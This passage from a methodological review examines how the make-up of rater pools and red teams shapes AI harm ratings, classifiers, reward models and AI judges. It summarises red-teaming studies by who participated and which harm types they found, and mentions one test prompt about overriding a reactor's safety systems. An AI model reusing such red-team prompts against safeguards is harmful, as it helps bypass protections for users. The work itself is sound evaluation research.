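Mishra and colleagues offer measures that need no anchors. These measures show how well a group's scores match a set of safe-or-unsafe labels, used as a proxy for true severity. For DIVE, the researchers tried two sets of labels. One came from five expert raters per image, who followed written guidelines, and the other came from the crowd, excluding the group being tested.

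Two imaginary groups score the same 30 images from 0 to 2. Each group gives ten images a 0, ten a 1 and ten a 2, and 15 of the 30 images are labeled unsafe in the reference.

| Score | Unsafe images among group P's ten | Unsafe images among group Q's ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |

*Monotonic precision area* measures whether higher scores go with a higher share of unsafe images. That share is the score's precision, so group P's precisions are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The formula is

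MPA = (1/M) × Σ_s Σ_{i<s} [precision(s) − highest precision at any score from 0 to i]

where M is the largest possible total: 2 for this scale and 6 for DIVE's five steps. For group P, score 1 contributes 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and score 2 contributes (0.9 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.2. The total is 1.6, so the MPA is 0.80. Group Q's precision falls from 0.3 to 0.2 before rising to 1.0. Score 1 contributes −0.1 and score 2 contributes 0.7 + 0.7, which gives an MPA of 0.65.

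*Weighted recall area* is the probability that a random unsafe image gets a higher score than a random safe one, with ties counting as failures:

WRA = Σ_s P(score below s, if safe) × P(score is s, if unsafe)

For group P, this is (9/15 × 5/15) + (14/15 × 9/15) = 0.76. For group Q, it is (7/15 × 2/15) + (15/15 × 10/15) = 0.73. Group Q separates safe from unsafe images almost as well as group P, but whether it rates an image 0 or 1 has little relation to the reference.

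Latinx and East Asian subgroups in DIVE resembled group Q when Mishra and colleagues used the experts as the reference. They had the lowest MPA, but their WRA was similar to other raters'. For Latinx raters, the low MPA seems to come mostly from sexual images, where theirs was 0.34 and the other ethnic groups' ranged from 0.41 to 0.45. For violence and for bias, they had the second-highest MPA of the five ethnic groups.

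With the crowd as the reference, Black subgroups were lowest on both measures. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because Black raters agreed with one another (0.257) about as well as South Asian raters did (0.258), and better than Latinx or East Asian raters did. But they had the lowest agreement with everyone else, at 0.230.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines cover harms to marginalised groups better than the crowd's judgement does. They may be right, but the results for bias, where this would be most likely to show, hardly support it. When compared with the experts, Black raters had a combined score of 0.296 on bias images and white raters had 0.294.

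Responsiveness is therefore always measured against somebody's idea of severity. A developer would lose Black raters first by keeping those who best matched the crowd, and Latinx and East Asian raters first by keeping those who best matched the guidelines. Mishra and colleagues say that nobody should use the measures to exclude groups, and propose selecting the most responsive raters from every group. This protects the number of raters in each group, but it still favours members who agree with the crowd or the guidelines, whichever is used as the reference.

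How raters use the scale can also lower the results. In Mishra and colleagues' simulations, raters who shifted many of their scores downwards had lower WRA but kept most of their MPA. A low result is a reason to check the images concerned and how the group spread its scores before drawing conclusions about values.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Careless raters and raters with no settled opinion both tend to contradict themselves, so researchers show raters the same item twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that one rater in PRISM, the dataset of people's own chatbot conversations, scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a rater scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases and formed one on the spot in 14. Most of the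 remaining cases came from confusion about the task.

These proportions don't measure how common such raters are, because the researchers looked only at contradictions. The overall rate in PRISM is also unclear, because Ghafouri and colleagues report 20% of similar pairs in their main results but 55% in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold.

The researchers also compared prompts in PluriHarms that make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of these comparisons, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart on the 100-point scale. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average score was also 15 points higher for the first version. Random variation would have largely cancelled out in the averages, so raters probably saw a difference between two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent.

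For routine checks, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They think it takes 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person's consistency, so that person has to rate roughly 190 to 400 items. DIVE's raters saw about 50 each. With so few items per rater, a developer can estimate a group's consistency but not an individual rater's.

Obvious items help separate carelessness from indecision, because careless raters get even those wrong, while undecided raters waver mainly on hard cases. Repeating an item won't show whether a rater reads the question differently, since a person can misread it the same way every time.

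### What a consistency filter removes

The most striking claim by Ghafouri and colleagues is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. This filter doesn't use repeated items. It gives each rater a ratio for each harm theme, such as privacy:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the rater's scores

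Ghafouri and colleagues treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it can also occur because prompts on one theme differ greatly in severity. A rater who scores five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of severity, could easily have a ratio near 1. A rater who gives all five 100 has a ratio of 0. The filter would keep the second rater and might well drop the first, who was paying closer attention.

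Filtering out inconsistent raters also has a smaller effect than the reported figures suggest. With panels of five, the verdict changed on 17 of 150 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters took part, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The headline figure of 18.7% appears to add the two, in which case removing the less consistent half would change the verdict on about 11% of prompts. Similarly, the 13-point shift in mean ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues attribute to filtering is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half moves the pool's average by about half as much.

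Whatever the ratio measures, its correlation with a rater's average harm score was −0.65, so the filter mostly removes permissive people. A developer who applied it would get a stricter threshold and might believe the data had only become cleaner.

Such a filter might also remove more of one demographic group than another. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, but they had only 97 raters for this analysis. Women's ratio was an estimated 0.044 higher than men's, which was not significant at the 5% level. That difference is about half the standard deviation of raters' typical ratios, which was about 0.09. If the estimate is right, a filter that drops the less consistent half of raters would drop about 60% of the women and 40% of the men. The true difference could also be zero, so a developer should count whom a filter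 removes, by group and by average score, before using it.

### Inferring each rater's rules

Oesterling and colleagues infer raters' reasons from their labels, using what they call annotator policy models, because asking raters directly is expensive and people often can't report accurately how they decided. Software first lists which features are present in each text, such as a mention of a weapon or a chatbot that changes the subject. It then searches for simple rules, of the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C is", that reproduce one rater's labels. Any text that no rule covers counts as safe. Because all raters' rules draw on the same list of features, a developer can compare two raters and see which rules only one of them follows.

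To check the method, Oesterling and colleagues told a language model to label texts as if weapons were acceptable, and then as if drugs were. The rules inferred from its labels correctly showed the difference. In tests on five language models' labels, the inferred rules predicted 71% to 83% of new labels, but some sets of rules missed about half of the items the language model had flagged. These tests used AI judges, so they don't establish how well inferred rules would describe a person in DICES, where each rater labelled just 350 conversations.

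The DICES findings are still plausible. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Experts labeled these examples "safe". Clearer instructions would fix the first problem. The other two require someone to decide whether dodging a racist remark is good enough, which involves values as well as wording.

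Oesterling and colleagues also compared groups of raters. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials as a group called this unsafe, and older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters objected when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, while those with no more than a high school education didn't. Single conversations can't establish a general difference between generations or levels of education. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the method shows what raters disagree about but not why. The college-educated raters might know more about medicine, or just be warier of chatbots that give advice.

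### A sequence for practitioners

The steps below start with the easiest checks and with problems that would make later checks unreliable. Several causes can contribute to the same gap in ratings, so a developer should measure the gap again after each step.

1. **Find the items behind the gap.** Confirm that both groups saw the same mix, then pick out the items on which they differ most. If the whole gap comes from one theme, study that theme.
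2. **Look for carelessness.** Use obvious items and repeats, and discard ratings only from people who fail on both. Count the removals by group first.
3. **Ask what the question meant.** Interview about ten people from each group, including some who flagged the disputed items and some who didn't. If they understood the question differently, rewrite it and start again, because no later correction can recover answers to a question that people didn't think they were answering.
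4. **Supply the missing knowledge.** Explain the disputed items to a random half of each group. If the gap closes in that half, give everyone the explanation.
5. **Check the scale.** Add anchors, and ask whether the system should allow each item. If the groups' scores differ but their placements and their yes/no answers match, calibrate the scores or set the threshold from the yes/no answers.
6. **See whether opinions last.** Repeat the disputed items a week or two later. If members of a group often change their answers, don't report an average as the group's view.
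7. **Treat what remains as tolerance.** Only now does it make sense to recruit more of one group or to reweight the ratings.

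## Check who sat on the red team and which harms were missed

Recruiting more raters or reweighting their ratings can only correct judgments about items already in the dataset. If nobody on the red team thinks to look for a harm, the dataset contains no examples of it for raters to judge.

Coverage is the share of harm types that a dataset's items include, while severity is how bad each item seems to its raters. Even a rater pool that matches the target population exactly can only tell a developer about severity. Gaps in coverage are also harder to notice than disagreements about severity, because the ratings show where two groups disagree about an item but not which items are missing.

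### One believer, eighteen outsiders

Suppose an image generator tends to draw a religious ceremony in a way that believers find insulting. During a red-teaming exercise, each outsider has a 2% chance of finding this and each believer has a 30% chance. If they work independently, a team of m outsiders and n believers finds it with probability

1 − 0.98ᵐ × 0.7ⁿ

| Outsiders | Believers | Probability that the team finds the harm |
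|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.97 |

One believer is about as likely to find the insult here as 18 outsiders together, since 0.98¹⁸ is roughly 0.7. A 90% chance of finding it would take 114 outsiders or seven believers.

A rater pool should reflect the proportions of the target population, at least after weighting, but a red team needs a few people from every group that might spot harms the others miss. If believers are 3% of the population, a randomly chosen team of ten will include none of them about three times in four.

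### Who took part

The best-known older dataset comes from Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked 324 US-based crowd workers to try to provoke chatbots, and let them decide what counted as harmful. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. None was under 25. About 50 of the 324 workers produced some 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Because the researchers collected the data anonymously, they couldn't check whether different groups had found different harms.

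Public exercises recruit more widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise, run with the US standards agency NIST, that any adult living in the US could join. It enrolled 457 people, but the organisers had already decided what to look for: harmful advice from a meal planner, errors from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and TV guide. They then picked a second team from the 30 highest scorers. Kennedy and colleagues say this team was broad in background and culture, but give no figures. Choosing by score keeps the people who are best at eliciting harms that somebody else has named, and they may not be the best at thinking of new ones.

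### Eliciting a harm that somebody has named

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared red-teamers from targeted groups with outsiders. The 225 red-teamers, all living in the US, tried to make a chatbot break safety rules. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Members of that group held half of these conversations and outsiders the other half.

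Group members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%, which is not a significant difference. When rating conversations, however, group members were more likely than outsiders to say that the chatbot had broken a rule.

But we can learn little about coverage from this experiment, because everybody already knew which harm to elicit and whom to target. In the ceremony example, this would be like telling the outsiders about the insult and asking them to reproduce it. When the researchers counted any broken rule, members succeeded in 41% of conversations and outsiders in 35%. Members may have come across more harms that they weren't looking for, but the difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.10).

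Instructions have a clearer effect on coverage. Weidinger and colleagues took conversations from three red-teaming exercises, and real conversations in which users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable, and sorted them into 20 topics. The table gives the share of each set that fell under six of the topics.

| Topic | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON hacker conference, 2023 | STAR, 2024 | Flagged by users |
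|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | under 1% | 12% | under 1% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |

STAR's red-teamers concentrated on bias because their instructions focused on it. The other two teams had freer instructions, but each still concentrated on a few topics. None of the three spent much time on advice and recommendations, the topic that users flagged most. Users may flag a reply because it is useless rather than harmful, and the chatbots differed, so the 30% doesn't measure how much harm comes from advice. But it does suggest that developers should compare a red team's topics with users' complaints.

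### Red-teaming a stereotype about oneself

In South Korea, people look down on graduates of universities outside Seoul. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates who had faced this prejudice. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express it. The participants judged the replies themselves and rated 52 of their 82 attempts as successful.

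The most common harm, which participants marked 35 times, was a reply that assumed these graduates were inferior. They also marked 27 cases in which a chatbot described discrimination accurately but didn't criticise it. And they objected when a chatbot advised graduates to overcome discrimination through their own effort, which an outsider could easily have accepted as sensible career advice.

The study included no outsiders, so we do not know whether they would have missed these harms. The participants also did not always record what bothered them. Many put their discomfort aside and classed a reply as safe if it was based on statistics.

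The work raised participants' distress by 1.08 standard deviations of the individual changes, a large effect. They also became more conscious of the stigma (0.71) and thought less well of their group (0.47), although their own self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. All 20 had passed a screening that excluded seven applicants with possible symptoms of trauma, so a less carefully chosen team might fare worse. However, 14 said they would have liked more time, and many valued the chance to protect others.

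Kim and colleagues had no comparison group and no long-term follow-up, so they can't tell whether hostile material about one's own group hurts more than other harmful material, or how long the effects last.

The STAR result suggests a way to reduce this burden. If outsiders who know what harm to look for can elicit it about as well as members of the group, members could describe the harms and leave most of the eliciting to others. Nobody in these studies tried this, and it might not work for prejudices that take detailed local knowledge to recognise.

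### Local red teams

In PLACES, the largest localised exercise, students at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab tested image generators. They submitted 26,139 harmful images with the prompts that produced them (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, *Going PLACES*, 2026). The researchers compared these with 3,025 from Adversarial Nibbler, an open online challenge that used the same submission form. An estimated 57% of the challenge's participants were from North America.

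Many of the students' submissions didn't fit the form's harm categories. Students objected to images of people wearing sandals in a temple, the Indian flag used as a sofa cover, and a monitor lizard in a house, which one participant from Karnataka considered a very bad omen. In Nigeria, some considered a picture of a cat's eye harmful because they associated it with witchcraft. In Ghana, a request for a surgeon from the Ewe people produced an image of a white man operating on a sheep.

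Participants added their own explanation under "Other" for 15% to 22% of submissions in Ghana, Karnataka and Punjab, but for only 0.3% in Nigeria. A gap that large probably has more to do with how each university ran the exercise than with culture.

Finding such an image shows only that the red team covered this kind of harm. Raters still have to judge how severe it is, and somebody has to decide whose judgement counts. Most people outside Karnataka would presumably see nothing wrong with the lizard, and Rastogi and colleagues leave open what a developer should do about it.

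The comparison also can't show how much the students' backgrounds mattered, because the students attended workshops on AI harms, and the researchers reviewed their submissions weekly and encouraged them to draw on their own surroundings. The students also submitted nearly nine times as many images as the online participants. A larger share of the online challenge's prompts contained a culturally specific reference (74%, against 58% in PLACES), but those references were more often about art, while the students' covered a wider range, including food, places, ritual and law. One prolific person accounted for much of the online material that was unlike anything in PLACES.

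All the participants were students, and the training was in English, so people with less education or less exposure to Western media might have found other harms. The work was also hard on the students. In Punjab, where the project paid for a counsellor, about 39% of them used the service.

Singapore's government ran a similar exercise for chatbots in late 2024, covering cultural bias in nine countries and ten languages. According to *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), the chatbots' safeguards were weaker in the regional languages than in English. A team that worked only in English would have missed this, whatever its members' backgrounds.

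### How organisations choose

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or closely related work. One team consisted of four part-time interns. In another project, six junior staff tested a system that 17 senior engineers defended. One company recruited especially aggressive users, who may represent malicious users well but not vulnerable ones.

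People's tolerance for disturbing material can also affect whether they stay on a red team. At one company, men who were uncomfortable with testing for AI-generated pornography left or moved to other work, and managers replaced them with women, whom the managers thought less likely to quit. If people who find such material hard to bear keep leaving, those who remain may tolerate more than the public does.

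Some of these teams had little say in what they looked for. One expert worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms that government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled. A red-teamer at a social media company said his team's discussions stayed within its assigned keywords. When Ren and colleagues asked whom the work was meant to protect, the answers were vague and ranged from teenagers to the company's customers.

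Researchers who build red-teaming datasets also narrow the range of harms they cover. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 of these researchers, all with a background in computer science. None had worked with experts from other fields on red-teaming. Ten reused existing datasets and generally kept their harm categories. One who started from scratch collected stigmas by asking people and reading the literature, but kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the US.

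Anthropic's 2022 dataset is one of four that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list as widely used. If later researchers reuse it without adding new harms, whatever its 50 or so most active contributors overlooked stays missing. (Only three of the interviewees came from industry, so the interviews are a weak guide to what companies do.)

### Skill or identity?

For some harms, knowledge of a subject probably matters more than identity. A team could match the population's demographics and still miss a dangerous drug interaction if nobody on it knew any medicine. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which medical professionals found critical risks in healthcare AI that technical teams had overlooked. Practice also matters. Most of the Korean participants struggled at first and improved quickly after their first success, so some of the apparent benefit of lived experience may be skill gained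 through practice.

Expertise also has limits. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked on a therapy chatbot that psychologists had helped design. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them.

Most of the evidence can't show whether red teamers find harms because of their identity or their skill. STAR compared members of a group with outsiders but specified the harm in advance. The Korean study and PLACES gave participants more freedom to discover harms but included no outsiders with the same training. A better experiment would give members and outsiders equal training, equal time and open-ended instructions, then count the types of harm that only one group found. Raters from each group would judge the results without knowing who had produced them.

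### What to record and report

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of case studies, argues that developers should disclose enough about an exercise for others to tell whether it covered the harms that concern them. At a minimum, that means recording:

- **The people:** their backgrounds, languages and relevant expertise, and how the developer recruited them.
- **The effort:** how many hours each person worked and how many items each contributed, so that 50 busy people don't pass for 324.
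- **The instructions:** the harm categories and where they came from, any examples that participants saw, and anything that was off limits.
- **The results:** the types of harm found, which groups found each one, and what people wrote under "Other".
- **The welfare measures:** pay, screening, counselling, and how many people used the support or left early.

Giving each participant a random code lets the developer link results to backgrounds without naming anyone.

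Two red teams that work separately can provide a rough estimate of how many harms both missed. Suppose the first finds 40 types of harm, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's list. If it also found half of all harms, the total is about 60. Together the teams found 50, so they missed about 10.

This estimate is too low if both teams miss the same harms. Two teams of outsiders, for example, might produce nearly identical lists and both miss the insulting ceremony. If the teams have very different backgrounds, their lists may overlap so little that the estimate is too high, but that error is safer because it leads the developer to look for more harms.

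## Trace the pool's tolerance into classifiers, reward models and AI judges

Software trained on raters' labels applies their tolerance to millions of items they never saw. Some developers replace raters with an AI judge (a language model that rates items), but its ratings also imply a harm threshold, and somebody has to check which people's threshold it resembles.

### What a majority label leaves out

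Suppose 60% of a pool's raters would flag jokes of a certain kind. If three raters judge each joke and the developer keeps only the majority verdict, 65% of the jokes are labelled harmful. With 25 raters per joke, 85% are. An ideal classifier trained on those labels would give the jokes a score of 0.65 or 0.85, although 60% of raters object in both cases. With a cut-off of 0.8, the developer would allow the jokes if three raters had judged each one and block them if 25 had.

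Training on soft labels, meaning the share of raters who flagged each item, avoids this problem. The score would be 0.60 however many raters judged each joke. But it still wouldn't show who objected. If the pool is split evenly between groups A and B, and 90% of A and 30% of B would flag the jokes, the score of 0.60 is far from both groups' rates.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, compared majority labels with soft labels on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers had labelled each post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal", and they disagreed on about half. The researchers trained BERT, a small, fairly old language model, on the majority labels. It matched the majority label on 80% of the test posts where all three raters had agreed, but on only 58% of the disputed ones. Training on soft labels instead changed each figure by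 less than a percentage point.

A second panel of humans would probably show a similar drop. Suppose raters choose between two labels, and every rate of objection from 0% to 100% is equally common among the posts. Three new raters would then reach the same majority 86% of the time after a unanimous verdict but only 63% of the time after a 2–1 split, a gap of 23 points. HateXplain has three labels, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the drop comes largely from labels that would change with new raters. That fits the researchers' conclusion that the problem lies in label collection rather than model training.

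When the model was wrong about a post that raters had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", its average confidence was 0.71 if it had been trained on majority labels and 0.65 if it had been trained on soft labels. A developer who sends uncertain items to human moderators would therefore catch more of these errors with soft labels, even though the model makes about as many with either kind of label.

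Muhumuza and colleagues also trained a version that predicted the labels of 106 individual raters separately and then averaged the predictions. Its confidence on such errors fell to 0.50, but it did worse on disputed posts, matching 55% of the majority labels. The researchers acknowledge that averaging again discards the disagreement between raters.

Raters split between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 43% of the 950 disputed test posts, with nobody choosing "normal". A service that blocks both would treat all of these posts the same way, but for a service that bans only hate speech, one rater's change of mind would reverse the label.

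With three raters per post and no demographic data, nobody can tell whether the outvoted rater shares a community's view or has an unusual personal standard. Misreading seems a less likely explanation, because raters marked the words that led to their choice, and those who disagreed about the label marked much the same words.

### One model, different raters

The most direct way to see a pool's influence is to train the same model on different people's labels. Suvarna and colleagues did this with ModelCitizens, a dataset of posts judged by both members of the targeted group and outsiders. They fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on each set of labels, then compared each copy's judgments with those of targeted-group members on 669 other posts.

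| Labels used for fine-tuning | Agreement with in-group labels |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Both groups combined | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on labels for this kind of post, regardless of who supplied them. In-group labels added 2.9 points over out-group labels, or about 19 posts, but only two posts over the combined labels. The in-group also supplied the labels used to score the models, which gave the model trained on in-group labels an advantage. The experiment supports including in-group raters in the pool, but it is weak evidence for using only them.

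Reward models can turn a modest majority into a near-certainty. Raters compare two chatbot replies, and the reward model learns a score, r, for each reply so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60% of raters prefer a crude joke to a polite refusal, the joke's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. In the standard version of this training, the optimum multiplies the chatbot's original odds of telling the joke by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so a chatbot that used to tell the joke half the time would now tell it 98% of the time. If only 40% of the pool had preferred the joke, the chatbot would tell it 2% of the time.

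In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), researchers fine-tuned seven models on feedback from different groups. Training on women's feedback produced less toxic output than training on men's (a pooled difference of 0.035, p = 0.002). Training on feedback from liberals rather than conservatives, or from white rather than Black raters, produced higher scores for emotional awareness. Each difference appeared only in the quality the raters had judged. For example, the model trained on women's toxicity ratings showed no significant change in emotional awareness. A developer therefore can't assume that balancing the pool for one kind of harm will correct the threshold for another.

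### Deployed tools compared with other raters

Rastogi and colleagues compared DIVE's raters with policy raters and two existing classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The policy raters called 24% of the 1,000 prompt-image pairs unsafe, LlavaGuard 34% and ShieldGemma 25%. Although these totals are similar, the three often disagreed about which images were unsafe, and all three called the same image unsafe in only 9% of cases.

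| Category | Pairs | All three said "safe" | All three said "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 68% | 4% |
| Sexual | 300 | 38% | 17% |
| Violent | 250 | 35% | 8% |

All three missed many of the bias images that DIVE's raters found harmful. For sexual images, the miss rates were lower.

The policy raters' result is partly an artefact, because DIVE favours images on which these same raters disagreed. In the collection that DIVE drew from, a majority of policy raters had called about 53% of images unsafe, so the selection itself brought the figure down to 24%. The reference was also strict, because it took the higher of each rater's answers about harm to themselves and harm to others. ShieldGemma's built-in policies cover sexual, violent and dangerous images but not bias, so many of its misses reflect what Google designed it to look for, and a diverse rater pool can't fix a missing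 category.

Text tools also matched the judgments of targeted groups poorly. On the ModelCitizens test posts, Perspective matched in-group raters' labels 58.6% of the time, OpenAI's moderation tool 63.6% and Meta's Llama Guard 3 68.7%. About 60% of the posts in the dataset are non-toxic, so a tool that flagged nothing would have done about as well as Perspective.

Perspective matched the in-group's ratings on 51% of posts about Black people and 69% of posts about women. Part of that gap arises because a larger share of the posts about Black people are toxic. A tool that flagged nothing would score about 52% on posts about Black people and 62% on posts about women. The test also had only about 70 posts about Black people, so the 51% figure has a margin of error of around 12 points.

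### Reclaimed slurs

Members of some groups use slurs aimed at their own group as terms of friendship or pride. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters judged posts containing one of three slurs, with 100 posts per slur. They said whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the targeted group, and whether it should if the author didn't. Perspective scores only the text, so it gives the same score in both cases.

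The researchers compared Perspective's "identity attack" score for each post with the share of raters who would report it. For the slur against Black people, the average difference was 0.42 when raters imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined somebody else. No post containing that word scored below 0.40. Black users who use the word among themselves therefore face a threshold that fits outsiders better. For the slur against women, the average difference was slightly smaller when raters imagined a woman as the author (0.18) than when they imagined somebody else (0.22).

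Some of these differences would remain with a perfect tool. If half of a community would report a post, the share in a sample of six raters will differ from 0.5 by an average of 0.16. A difference of 0.14 is therefore about as small as anyone could expect, while 0.42 is far too large for the small sample to explain. The researchers also assumed that Perspective's scores are well-calibrated probabilities, so part of any mismatch could come from how the tool scales its scores.

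In-group raters often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on whether to report a post by an in-group author was only 0.17 to 0.20 for the three slurs, where 0 is the level expected from random ratings. Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a community doesn't qualify anyone to give its single correct answer. They recruited all of their raters through networks for people who work in AI, so other members of these communities might have disagreed in different ways.

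In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) tested one possible remedy, which is to estimate who wrote a post. They trained a model to predict whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, then combined its signals with those of a hate speech model. On Italian and Spanish posts, the combined system performed statistically no better than a standard classifier. A service that used such a system would also be guessing its users' sexual orientation, which could put them at risk.

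### Choosing an AI judge is choosing a threshold

AI judges differ from one another as much as groups of raters do. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six models about 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. The models could label each request "safe", "dual-use" or "unsafe". Command-A labeled 1% unsafe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 29% unsafe. But all six models labeled very few requests about violence and other obvious harms "safe".

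Agreement can also be misleading. GPT-4o mini gave the same safety verdict to every reply in the advice category and to all its translations, so its perfect consistency is no evidence that it can tell a safe reply from an unsafe one.

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on a larger scale. The researchers had 23 recent models, including frontier models, write about 650,000 stories, and identified 1,580 pairs of traits that the models combined unusually often, such as being Jewish and working in finance. The same models and 247 people in Britain then rated from 1 to 5 how much each pair reinforces a harmful stereotype.

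The models' average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.62. The models rated stereotypes about income, education, age, religion and immigration status 0.13 to 0.31 points lower than people did, and stereotypes about gender slightly higher. The pattern was similar for American, European and Chinese models after the researchers adjusted for each model's overall strictness. A panel of several companies' models would therefore reduce differences in strictness but not the shared gaps between models and people.

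These gaps are relative to the British panel, which was 90% white. Le Jeune and colleagues chose raters from a single country for consistency, and accept that they may have missed stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere. A model that matched this panel perfectly would share its tolerance. Each pair received only about eight human ratings, so the averages are also noisy, which lowers the correlation even if a model judges well.

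### Asking a model to answer as a group

If models could imitate particular groups, a developer could fill the gaps in a rater pool cheaply. Rastogi and colleagues tested this on DIVE with a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, which is far smaller than leading models. When the prompt gave no demographic information, the rank correlation between the model's scores and people's was 0.02. It rose to 0.23 when the prompt told the model to take the perspective of, say, a South Asian woman of a certain age. Adding examples of ratings made no further difference.

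The increase may have nothing to do with demographics. The prompts that named a group also defined 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe, whereas the other prompt gave the 0-to-4 range without defining either end. A fair test would define the scale in every prompt. It would also include prompts that name the wrong group, because if a prompt naming Black women predicts white men's ratings as well as one naming white men does, the prompts have not captured either group's perspective.

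*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which tested other models, gives a further reason for doubt. It reports that naming a group pushes all of a judge's ratings in one direction, and that the direction doesn't reliably depend on the group. For offensiveness, the more a prompt raised the ratings, the further they moved from the group's own ratings (a correlation of −0.93). Politeness ratings started too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people, so the same upward push usually brought them closer to people's ratings. A developer who tested only politeness might wrongly conclude that the judge could reproduce each group's ratings.

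Saakyan and colleagues asked a harder question: could models predict whether most people in each quadrant of the cultural map would call an item unsafe? They fine-tuned two small models on human verdicts and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to imitate the raters. They scored all four by F1 and compared them with a rule that calls everything unsafe. If p is the share of items that are unsafe, that rule's F1 is

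2p / (1 + p)

For example, the rule scores 0.57 when 40% of items are unsafe. The models beat the rule on DICES-990 and CREHate, but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all four quadrants. They did no better than the rule for secular countries with survival values or for traditional countries with self-expression values.

The comparison is a little harsh, since F1 gives no credit for recognising safe items and a rule that blocks everything would be useless in a product. Some of the human verdicts are also based on as few as three votes. But a model that can't clearly beat the block-everything rule is a poor substitute for raters from those countries. Saakyan and colleagues found models more useful for choosing which items to send to people.

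Low variation between imitated groups doesn't show that an AI judge represents those groups either. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) gave three models prompts with demographic profiles attached. They treat the small effect of the profiles (0.12 on their measure) as a sign that the evaluation is "demographically robust", but they didn't compare the scores with ratings from people who fit the profiles. If those people disagree, a judge whose verdicts barely change between profiles doesn't reflect their disagreement.

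### Would stronger models do better?

The answer is probably yes, though the best evidence doesn't concern harm ratings. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predicted the spread of people's answers in 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas and other tasks. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than assuming every answer is equally popular. If 70% of a group says yes and a model predicts 60%, its error is half that of a 50–50 guess, so it scores about 50.

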